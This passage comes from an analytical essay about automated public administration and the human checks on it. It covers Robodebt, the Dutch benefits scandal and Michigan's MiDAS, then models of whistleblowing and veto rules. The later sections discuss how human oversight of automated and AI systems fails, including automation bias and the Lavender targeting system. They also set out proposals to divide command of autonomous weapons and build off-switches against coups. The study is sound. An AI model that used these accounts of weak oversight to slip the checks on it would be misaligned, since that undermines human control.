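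Some people inside the agency objected. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, said she had been unaware of any issues with the system, but she stopped it from deciding fraud cases around August 2015, after staff warned her that it was finding fraud too often. IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* instead attributes the change to federal pressure and a lawsuit, and dates it to September. The court's chronology supports the earlier date, though federal officials had begun reviewing the agency that year and outsiders were already complaining. In July, Michigan Public (2015) quoted Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed people and had noticed a surge in fraud cases when the new system began.

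If the staff warnings were decisive, reporting worked where refusal could not, but only after the computer had been deciding cases for 22 months. Compensation came in a $20 million settlement nearly nine years after the false accusations, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### What discretion cost

The old caseworkers' freedom harmed some people. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule meant to racially integrate its housing projects. Applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies, whatever staff thought of them. Lipsky recounts how employees defeated the rule by telling favoured applicants, many of them elderly, poor and white, how to qualify as emergencies, and by mislaying other people's files. These methods resemble the false admissions by the veterans' doctors, but the housing staff used them to preserve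 segregation.

Dutch grant officers had prejudices too. They gave one girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis remark that an expert system would not have seen how the student arrived.

Lipsky thought the work itself partly caused such prejudice. Officials with too many cases need quick ways to sort people, and stereotypes provide them. Software removes that pressure, but its designers can build in their own prejudice, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed.

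Full automation may also improve legal accuracy. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions became much more legally sound when an expert system supported them completely. Most errors occurred when the system gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too heavily, an example of automation bias. In Michigan, however, the fully automated findings did worse. The comparison suggests that automation helps when designers can translate the law correctly, but otherwise repeats their mistake thousands of times.

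Bovens and Zouridis proposed ways to keep the gains of automation while reducing its rigidity. A hardship clause would let officials depart from the rules when following them would be unjust. Parliament could inspect how its laws were translated into code, and agencies could publish their decision trees. If Michigan had published its own, a lawyer such as Gray could have seen that an unreturned form counted as fraud before hundreds of people received letters.

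### What designers lack

Designers have more influence over the outcome than any caseworker had, but they are in a poor position to object. They work with categories and test records, so they see the baker in hospital, if at all, only as a missing form. Michigan's managers looked into a complaint that the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud. The head of its technology office testified that he and Geskey "did not find that to be the case". A caseworker who had met twenty confused claimants might have been less willing to accept that finding.

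Designers also need more authority than caseworkers did to act on a doubt. A caseworker could help the baker by making an exception in one file, but a designer has to change the rule for everyone, which requires approval. Geskey could not get the logic trees changed, even though he was a senior lawyer and a former director of the agency. Critics of resistance by officials can also reject an objection like his more easily, because it concerns the policy itself. But an objection to policy is more valuable when it succeeds, since changing one branch of a logic tree could have prevented thousands of false findings.

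Designers' obligations to the citizen are less clear. A Dutch caseworker had to prepare each decision carefully and justify it, and the person affected could challenge him in court. A contractor answers mainly to the agency that pays it. Two of the companies behind MiDAS argued that they were not state actors and so could not be sued for violating claimants' constitutional rights. The district court rejected that argument, but personal responsibility was harder to establish, even for the agency's leaders. Ferguson (2023) reports in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system but held that the leaders should not have to face a jury.

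## Internal dissent in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Michigan's managers kept an automated fraud system running for 22 months although some of their staff objected to it. Officials in Australia and the Netherlands objected to larger schemes, often in writing, but both schemes continued for years. Inquiries later recovered what these officials had written and compared it with what their superiors had told ministers, parliament and an ombudsman.

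### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, wanted to recover money from people who had earned more than they declared. The law assessed earnings fortnight by fortnight, but the department took each person's yearly total from the tax office, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

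Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. She receives A$500 in benefit for each of 13 fortnights. In January she finds a job, and by the end of June she has earned A$26,000. Averaging spreads this evenly over the year, assigning A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no job. If the rules ignore the first A$100 of fortnightly earnings and then reduce benefit by 50 cents per dollar, earning A$1,000 in a fortnight reduces it by A$450. The department therefore claims 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, from a woman who owes nothing.

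She could defeat the claim with evidence of what she had earned and when, for years as far back as 2010. If she did not, the department demanded the money. Staff had previously checked such cases with employers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, quotes a 2014 email on why the department wanted to end those checks. Tax data had flagged about 260,000 people for a single year, but staff could review only about 30,000. The new method would allow 866,857 reviews, and one manager expected it to save nearly A$1 billion over four years. The New Daily (2023) reports that the department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

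### How Dutch parents lost whole allowances

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether parents had qualified. Parents had to pay part of the fees themselves, and the authority read the law as all or nothing. If a father's childcare cost €10,000 a year, of which the allowance covered €9,000, and he could prove that he had paid only €800 of his €1,000 share, the authority demanded the whole €9,000 back.

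De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes how such demands accumulated for one mother. Over eight benefit years, the authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her, and only part of that was justified. It also took money from her housing and health allowances. In 2017 it seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month from a gross salary of about €3,718. She told a court that she had lost two homes because of the debts.

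An anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies, and the authority stopped the allowances of parents who used them before establishing that those parents had done anything wrong. The best-known investigation, CAF 11 or "Hawaï", concerned an agency in Eindhoven and about 300 families. Many of these families could no longer use childcare while the authority asked them for documents.

The authority also used a risk model that scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model was trained on past cases, but officials decided whether to stop a payment. Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. Neither scheme was an autonomous AI system, although Robodebt, like Michigan's software, came close to a system-level bureaucracy.

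### Legal advice before Robodebt began

Human Services needed the agreement of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. In October 2014, two Social Services officers thought the idea was bad but did not tell Human Services. Catherine Halbert told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she had thought it laughable, and Mark Jones told it that he had thought the idea so bad that he wanted to swear.

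Jones asked his own department for advice. David Mason, an acting director who dealt with means testing, replied on 7 November. He wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, that the debts might be legally wrong, and that he couldn't see how anyone could defend them in a tribunal or court. Five days later another official, Kimber, told several colleagues that they would take the idea "off the table" and would let Human Services know once they had formal legal advice. One of those colleagues was Serena Wilson, who became a deputy secretary in January.

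Simon Jordan, a lawyer in the department, gave that advice on 18 December. He wrote in a single sentence that debts calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody told Human Services before Christmas. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Kimber wrote in a draft email in January that neither policy nor legislation supported the proposal, but a later version was milder.

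Human Services had its own evidence from November, when a project officer tested averaging on records for 2010–11 and 94 per cent of the cases produced a debt. A December draft of the budget proposal included a checklist on which somebody had ticked "no" beside the question of whether the plan needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about it.

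In February 2015 Human Services told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. In March a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the two departments prepared the proposal.

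Mason identified the flaw in a week, before anyone had received a debt notice. His job was to advise, and the ministers who made the decision did not see his advice. The scheme ended five years after he wrote it. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) puts much of the blame on the heads of the departments' legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts. He argues that their silence allowed ministers to maintain that the scheme was lawful.

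### Colleen Taylor and the front line

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, learned of the problem from individual files. According to The Mandarin, she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that managers were asking staff to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". She called this a request to commit fraud.

A year later, in February 2017, she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The Northern Daily Leader reports that she accused Centrelink, the department's benefits agency, of effectively "stealing" from its customers. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that Campbell had repeatedly shown no interest in hearing about its problems, whoever raised them. Taylor retired in July 2017, and The Canberra Times reports that her warnings had gone unheeded. The department kept raising debts by averaging for another 28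 months.

Other front-line staff objected, though the evidence about them is weaker. The CPSU, the public service union, says the scheme continued despite "serious and sustained warnings" from experts and front-line staff. Johnson (2023) describes anonymous submissions from staff who told the royal commission that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. They wrote these accounts after the scheme collapsed, whereas Taylor's emails date from when it was running. Even after the collapse, they withheld their names for fear of repercussions, which helps to explain why so few had objected by name earlier.

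Taylor could object because she handled files in which the evidence contradicted the debt. Once the online system was running, recipients dealt mainly with a website, so fewer officers probably saw such contradictions.

### How officials misled the ombudsman

In January 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, the Commonwealth Ombudsman began to investigate. He was independent of both departments, and with Jordan's advice he would have known where to look.

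The royal commission found that Wilson met the Ombudsman's representatives on 16 January and did not mention the advice. When they later asked for any legal advice on averaging, Social Services sent it with a newer opinion, which the commission found was wrong and had been written under pressure. The department falsely said that the scheme had changed since Jordan considered it, and withheld the instructions he had worked from, which would have exposed the falsehood.

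Human Services paused the system in January and resumed it after the Ombudsman concluded in April that the system was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Halbert had settled the wording of the department's reply, but the commission cleared her of corruption.

Even Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell as head of Human Services, had trouble finding out whether the scheme was lawful. She asked her chief counsel, Annette Musolino, in 2018. The royal commission found that Musolino had dishonestly overstated the arguments in the scheme's favour, though the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found no corrupt conduct. Leon testified that the minister responsible, Stuart Robert, at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme. The Goulburn Post reported that Robert told journalists he had worked hard to get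 the legal advice and close it down.

### Sandra Palmen's memorandum

The best-documented objection in the Netherlands came from Sandra Palmen, who coordinated legal and technical questions in the tax authority's benefits branch. In December 2016 her manager asked her to look into CAF 11. In March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest court for benefits cases, ruled that the authority had broken the law when it stopped parents' allowances.

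Within days Palmen sent the managers a memorandum. She wrote that the authority had acted reprehensibly, and she advised it to change course and offer the parents compensation. According to a letter to parliament from the Belastingdienst, the tax authority, she also asked how parents' objections could have been left untouched for two years and why managers had wanted to appeal.

Several members of the management team discussed the memorandum but did not follow its advice. A newspaper concluded that it had been ignored, according to Nextens, a tax publisher. The authority also did not show it to the committee advising the government on compensation. According to *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), a letter from the government, members of parliament received part of it on 20 October 2020 and the rest on 4 December, more than three and a half years after she wrote it.

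Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who had pursued the affair for years, then asked why. In *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Tweede Kamer, 2021), he described the memorandum as official legal advice that officials had kept from almost everyone. Another speaker in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, claimed that the memorandum had made ministers more guarded, although it was meant to win the parents compensation. In June 2019 the state secretary for finance, Menno Snel, told the cabinet that the authority had acted unlawfully in CAF 11. His letter to parliament a week later did not use the word "unlawfully", an omission the speaker attributed to Palmen's memorandum.

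Other insiders went outside the authority. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws published stories that drew partly on internal documents, and Omtzigt and fellow MP Renske Leijten used what emerged to question ministers. Many of these sources stayed anonymous, so it is harder to say what each knew or whom they had told first.

### What ended the two schemes

No insider's objection ended Robodebt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, few people outside knew of his. Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, later took the government to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. Their cases meant the government had to prepare a public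 defence of averaging, and in September 2019 the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, told it that aspects of the method were unlawful.

In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone and conceded Amato's case. She did not need Mason's or Jordan's advice to win, because she could rely on the statute and her own debt notice. But the royal commission came only after a change of government in 2022. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis.

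Dutch parents could rely less on the courts. The Council of State had ruled for them on the stopped payments in CAF 11, but for years it upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law. It reversed that position only in October 2019, two years and seven months after Palmen's memorandum. By then the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had spent years on their cases, and journalists and members of parliament had taken up the affair. Snel resigned that December. A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

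### Accountability and compensation by late 2026

Australia has identified many of the officials responsible but punished few. SBS reports that a 2024 inquiry found that Campbell, Leon and ten unnamed officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. The New Daily (2024) reports that four people who still worked in the public service received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands. The rules did not allow penalties for anyone who had left.

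The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. Geoffrey Nettle, whom the commissioner appointed to reconsider the matter independently, decided in February 2025 that the commission should investigate. A deputy commissioner who had played no part in the original decision led the investigation. In March 2026 the commission published its findings that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not. The findings will not lead to prosecution of either Withnell or Wilson, because key admissions made to the investigators are inadmissible in a criminal court. Morrison welcomed the outcome in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission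 findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026).

The government refunded the money it had collected through averaging and cancelled the remaining debts. It also settled a class action for A$112 million. The claimants' lawyers later challenged that settlement, using evidence from the royal commission about what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

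Reform has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback, publication of the rules behind automated decisions, and a body to audit them. In November 2026 a think tank, the Centre for Public Integrity, warned that Australia risked repeating the scandal. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that the Centre gave the example of a tool that sets how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the staff who assess them are not allowed to correct it. A bill to regulate automated decisions was still before the House of Representatives.

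In the Netherlands, Palmen herself became the state secretary responsible for compensation. Her ministry had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases by the start of 2026, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Claims for further damages take longer. In July, more than 2,300 parents were applying through the ministry's online route and 75 of them had settled, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Vergoeden aanvullende schade gedupeerde ouders gaat sneller*. A foundation offering another route was handling about 300 applications a month in September. Palmen said it needed to handle at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026).

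She sent parliament a bill in October to clarify the steps and deadlines (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026). EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that a promised review of every case in which the authorities had removed a child from home would not go ahead for now. In November a court in The Hague held the state liable to the three children of the mother who had lost more than €200,000, but it treated her family as exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

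Officials also warned about the compensation scheme and got no response. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more. Its reporters relied on seven people close to the assessments and on internal emails and memos. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays their finding that senior officials and politicians had ignored several internal warnings, which delayed help for genuine victims. In September 2025, staff also warned in a memo that parents were not receiving all the relevant documents in their cases. De Kruif's *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet* quotes a spokesman for Palmen as saying that the memo never reached her.

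### Whether the dissent mattered

Someone who doubts that human dissent is worth preserving can point to both scandals. Mason, Jordan, Taylor and Palmen all saw what was wrong and told somebody senior, but the harm continued for another two and a half to five years. If software had replaced all four, the victims might have been no worse off.

But scandals are a biased sample, because governments don't appoint royal commissions when a department drops an unlawful plan after one critical email. Robodebt nearly ended that way, since Kimber had told his colleagues in November 2014 that they would drop the idea. How often such advice succeeds is unknown, and two famous failures aren't enough to estimate it.

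Neither scheme tested refusal on a large scale. The Australian and Dutch objectors mostly gave advice or reported concerns, and mostly to people who had an interest in continuing the schemes. Taylor's colleagues kept processing cases. Australia's automation had also removed some of the people who might have refused, because staff no longer had to ring an employer before the department raised a debt.

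Inquiries could show some of what leaders knew without internal dissent, though defenders of dissent claim otherwise. According to PwC's reconstruction of the history of Palmen's memorandum, the Dutch government's auditors saw it and decided that it added nothing new on this point. They had already traced senior officials' knowledge back to February 2014. Investigators in Australia also learned a good deal from people who were not objecting. When a colleague sent Social Services an analysis of the tax data in October 2014, for example, Withnell complained by email that "now we have given away control of it!"

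The claim holds better for individuals. The finding that Wilson concealed a legal doubt depended on Jordan having put that doubt in writing. Written objections also helped victims get more money, because the claimants who reopened the Australian settlement relied on evidence that officials had known the scheme might be unlawful. A record of Robodebt's calculations would have shown that the department divided a woman's income by 26, but not that Mason had told his colleagues this was unlawful.

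## How many humans must stay in the chain

Mason, Jordan, Taylor and Palmen were four of the many people who worked on the Australian and Dutch schemes. If such people are rare, a government that cuts an office from a hundred staff to five will probably lose them all. The effect depends on what the staff could have done, since one witness can report an abuse but refusal usually works only if many people join in. Where a rule requires two signatures, however, either signatory can stop the order by refusing. The probabilities in the calculations below are illustrative because nobody has measured how often officials report or refuse.

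### The chance that someone reports

Suppose each of n people who know of an abuse reports it with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that all stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.02, that chance is 0.87 with 100 people and 0.10 with five. For five people to reach 0.87, each would need to report with a probability of about 0.33.

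The formula assumes that people decide independently, but officials in one office share a manager and fear the same prosecutors. Suppose there is an even chance that a new secrecy law frightens everyone into silence, and that otherwise each person reports with probability 0.04. Each person's average probability of reporting is still 0.02, but the chance of a report from 100 people falls from 0.87 to 0.49. With five people it barely changes, from 0.10 to 0.09. Shared fear removes much of the large office's advantage, though the large office is still about five times as likely as the small one to produce a report.

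In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate p from three real secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. In each case, a single insider did the most to expose the secret. Grimes' lowest estimate was about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, a secret that 2,521 people share has a 5 per cent chance of coming out within five years, and one that 100 people share has about a one in 2,500 chance of coming out within a year.

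Critics give good reasons not to apply this rate to a small office. For the surveillance case, Grimes counted 30,000 people, roughly the agency's whole workforce, although most of them probably never saw the programmes that Edward Snowden exposed. If only 300 people knew, the true rate in that case was 100 times higher. He also left out secrets that never came out, and including them would lower the rate. His figure could therefore be too high or too low.

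### Why a larger group might stay silent

A clerk with 99 colleagues may assume that one of them will speak up. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In his game, everyone in a group of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts loses c, which is less than b, so each person would act if she were alone but would prefer someone else to do it.

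Suppose each person stays silent with probability q. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who stays silent gets b unless the other n − 1 people also stay silent, so on average she gets b(1 − q^(n−1)). In equilibrium the two choices are equally good, so q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that nobody acts is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the downside of acting is half as large as the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 0.25 with two people, 0.42 with five and 0.50 with 100. On these figures, cutting an office from 100 people to five would make a report slightly more likely.

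The result holds only under strict assumptions. Everyone must know about the abuse, know that the others know, and have the same amount to gain and lose. They must choose at the same time without talking and care only about their own outcomes, and one report must be enough to succeed. Diekmann's formula also covers only the equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. In other equilibria, one particular person reports and the rest rely on her.

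Most of these assumptions don't hold in real offices. Some people would report wrongdoing regardless of what their colleagues did, and a larger office is more likely to employ one of them. One report may also fail where several would succeed. Taylor's emails did not stop Robodebt, but fifty similar ones would have been harder to dismiss.

In experiments, people do hold back when others could act. John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85 per cent sought help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. But if five people each have a 31 per cent chance of acting, and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 84 per cent, about the same as for one person alone. When Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela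 Smith (2017) had people play Diekmann's game for money, members of larger groups volunteered less often, as he predicted, yet the larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer.

### The number of willing hands

Suppose a ruler has 100 people and each independently refuses an order with probability 0.3, so on average 70 are willing. He finds enough willing people less than 2 per cent of the time if the job needs 80, but practically always if it needs five.

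Most of the change in a ruler's chance of success happens within a narrow range. If software reduces the number of people he needs from 80 to 60, his chance rises from 2 per cent to 99 per cent. He might therefore escape this check by automating a quarter of the work. Lindsay's argument that automated armed forces will still need many people is less reassuring as a result.

A small staff can be a strong check if nobody can replace its members. If a ruler has only five qualified engineers and needs them all, all five will agree only 17 per cent of the time. If he needs five and has 100 to choose from, refusals hardly matter. General Xu's refusal in 1989 failed because he could be replaced.

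These figures also assume that each person decides independently whether to refuse, but Leipzig's militiamen and Milgram's volunteers were more willing to refuse when others did. Such influence makes it more likely that nearly everyone will refuse, or that nearly everyone will obey because nobody wants to go first.

### The power to block an order

Under a *two-person rule*, neither of two people can act without the other. For example, both officers in an American missile crew must take part in a launch. One refusal stops the order, so each extra approver raises the chance of blocking an unlawful order, but also of mistakenly blocking a lawful one. The table assumes that each approver independently refuses an unlawful order with probability 0.3 and a lawful one with probability 0.05.

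| Approvers, all of whom must agree | Chance of blocking an unlawful order | Chance of blocking a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |

The protection depends on requiring everyone to approve. If three approvals out of five are enough, it takes three refusals to block an order, and the chance of blocking an unlawful one falls to 16 per cent. On these figures, such a committee is about half as likely as a single officer to stop the abuse, even though it looks more cautious.

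A ruler can also defeat a two-person rule if he can replace whoever refuses. With ten qualified officers to choose from, he would fail to find two willing ones only about once in 7,000 attempts, even if he had picked none of them for loyalty.

### Whether an approver can recognise the wrong

An approver who would refuse an unlawful order must first notice that it is unlawful. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only their instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

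The same researchers later found that two-person crews made such errors about as often as individuals. So a second signature may add much less than the table suggests if both officers trust the same screen.

Soldiers have made similar mistakes with real weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, describes how an American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, when its operator had less than ten seconds to respond. The army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In a second accident, a tactical director ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The system fired automatically and destroyed another friendly aircraft. The director either hadn't known this would happen or had forgotten.

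Many governments respond to such risks by requiring a person to oversee the software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies ask. He argued that the policies can make matters worse, because a nominal overseer makes faulty software look safe and takes the blame when it fails. He proposed instead that agencies be required to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

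The term "human in the loop" can hide how little the human is involved. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) objects that the term sets no minimum standard for the person's involvement, and that people can draw the loop wherever they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only supervises if it covers just the car's speed. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that take general instructions from a human pilot. If one of them attacks a target the pilot never saw, officials could still describe the pilot as in the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would ask how much control people have over the whole process, including the earlier work of selecting targets.

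Even an attentive approver can judge only the information that reaches him. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems that retrieve, rank and summarise records to the palace officials of imperial China. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who began as messengers came to choose which reports the emperor saw first, although he kept the formal right to decide. If software summarised the minister's 6,000 opponents as "lapsed claims", a conscientious approver would see nothing wrong.

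Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Officials in these countries may have resolved failures before anyone outside noticed, which would leave less for the public to contest, or fewer failures may have occurred.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza, a few minutes in 1983

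In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an account by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham of an AI system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man.

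One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The approval records might settle the dispute, but they are secret. If the officers are right, requiring human approval did little to make anyone judge the targets. But it did mean that people saw how targets were approved, and six of them spoke to a journalist.

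The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov showed that an operator can overrule a machine under great pressure. He was on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the system was new and imperfect, and radar operators had seen nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

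Petrov had minutes to think, a second source of information, and an engineer's knowledge of the system. He had one alarm to judge, while the officer in Gaza described handling dozens of targets a day. Even so, Petrov later said he had been far from certain. He thought his colleagues, who had purely military training, might have reported an attack. Soviet leaders might still have waited for confirmation, since Petrov had no power to launch missiles himself. His case is good evidence that one person can be enough, but his account suggests that the outcome depended on who was on shift.

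### Dividing command over autonomous forces

Forethought suggests two ways to stop one person from commanding enough autonomous weapons for a coup, but says it is very unsure which rules would work best. Under the first, junior officers would each command a small group of weapons, so a general could command a large force only through them. Under the second, a large force could act as a unit, but several people would have to approve its orders. Bigger changes in its objectives would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

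Splitting command means that coup plotters must once again find enough people willing to join them. Suppose 20 officers each command 50 armed robots, and each refuses to join a coup with probability 0.3. If the plotters need 16 of the officers, they find enough only 24 per cent of the time. If they need five, they almost always succeed. Since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, splitting command may not prevent one. But officers who refuse also keep their robots and could use them to defend the government, an advantage not included in this calculation.

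When several people must all approve an operation, each of them has a veto. But in a war, an enemy could paralyse the force by killing one approver or cutting off their communications. The armed forces would therefore have good reason to demand substitutes or a majority rule, and either would weaken the veto. One compromise is to require unanimity only for operations inside the country, where a coup would take place and where delay usually does less harm than in a missile attack. Forethought also raises the more speculative idea of banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens, which would leave human troops to deal with any insurrection.

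A court is harder for a president to replace than an officer, but judges need time and accurate information. Even if orders take effect unless the court vetoes them, someone must tell it about an order before the force acts.

Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that people control and that works even if the AI misbehaves. One person might then stop a whole force that had begun to follow an unlawful order. But a plotter who seized the switch could disable the forces defending the government, so designers would have to divide control of it too.

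### A legal minimum of human involvement

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement if a mission made it necessary, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond immediately would be exempt.

ARI says that people need about three seconds to form a minimal understanding of a situation, and gain little after about seven. One of the studies it cites measured how quickly drivers in automated cars become aware of the traffic around them, but deciding whether a target is lawful is much harder. ARI also argues that Patriot operators could not exercise real control in ten seconds or less, which suggests that its five-second minimum is too short. It accepts that a delay alone can't guarantee meaningful oversight, and also calls for training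 and better displays. The officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza would have taken four times ARI's minimum.

Legislators have mostly avoided setting a time. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons as part of its annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase Pentagon policy already used without clearly defining. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The system must also keep records of how it selected targets, which could help someone report an abuse. The text bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

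Other bills are more specific about who must decide. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes a bill by Senator Adam Schiff that would give a designated human commander ultimate authority whenever AI-enabled weapons use force. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would forbid autonomous systems to carry out lethal strikes without human authorisation, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions". These bills would stop a government from removing people entirely, but a president could satisfy a requirement for one human commander by appointing someone who always agreed.

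Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026: *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). By mid-November Congress had still not agreed on the defence bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran.

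## Who fills the few human posts that remain

Rulers seldom fill posts in small offices or under two-person rules at random, although the calculations about those posts mostly assumed that they do. Rulers who fear their own soldiers have long chosen people for loyalty, and political scientists have studied how they do it and what they lose by it.

### Coup-proofing in Iraq

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examined how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria stopped their armies from overthrowing them. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, and half succeeded. The three regimes gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives and to members of their own tribe or sect. They built a second army beside the regular one, and several security agencies that watched the soldiers and each other. They also trained regular officers well, and found the money for all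 of this.

Training officers well can help prevent a coup. A skilled officer who is plotting one assumes that he may have to fight the second army, so he recruits more units before he acts, and each new conspirator makes discovery more likely.

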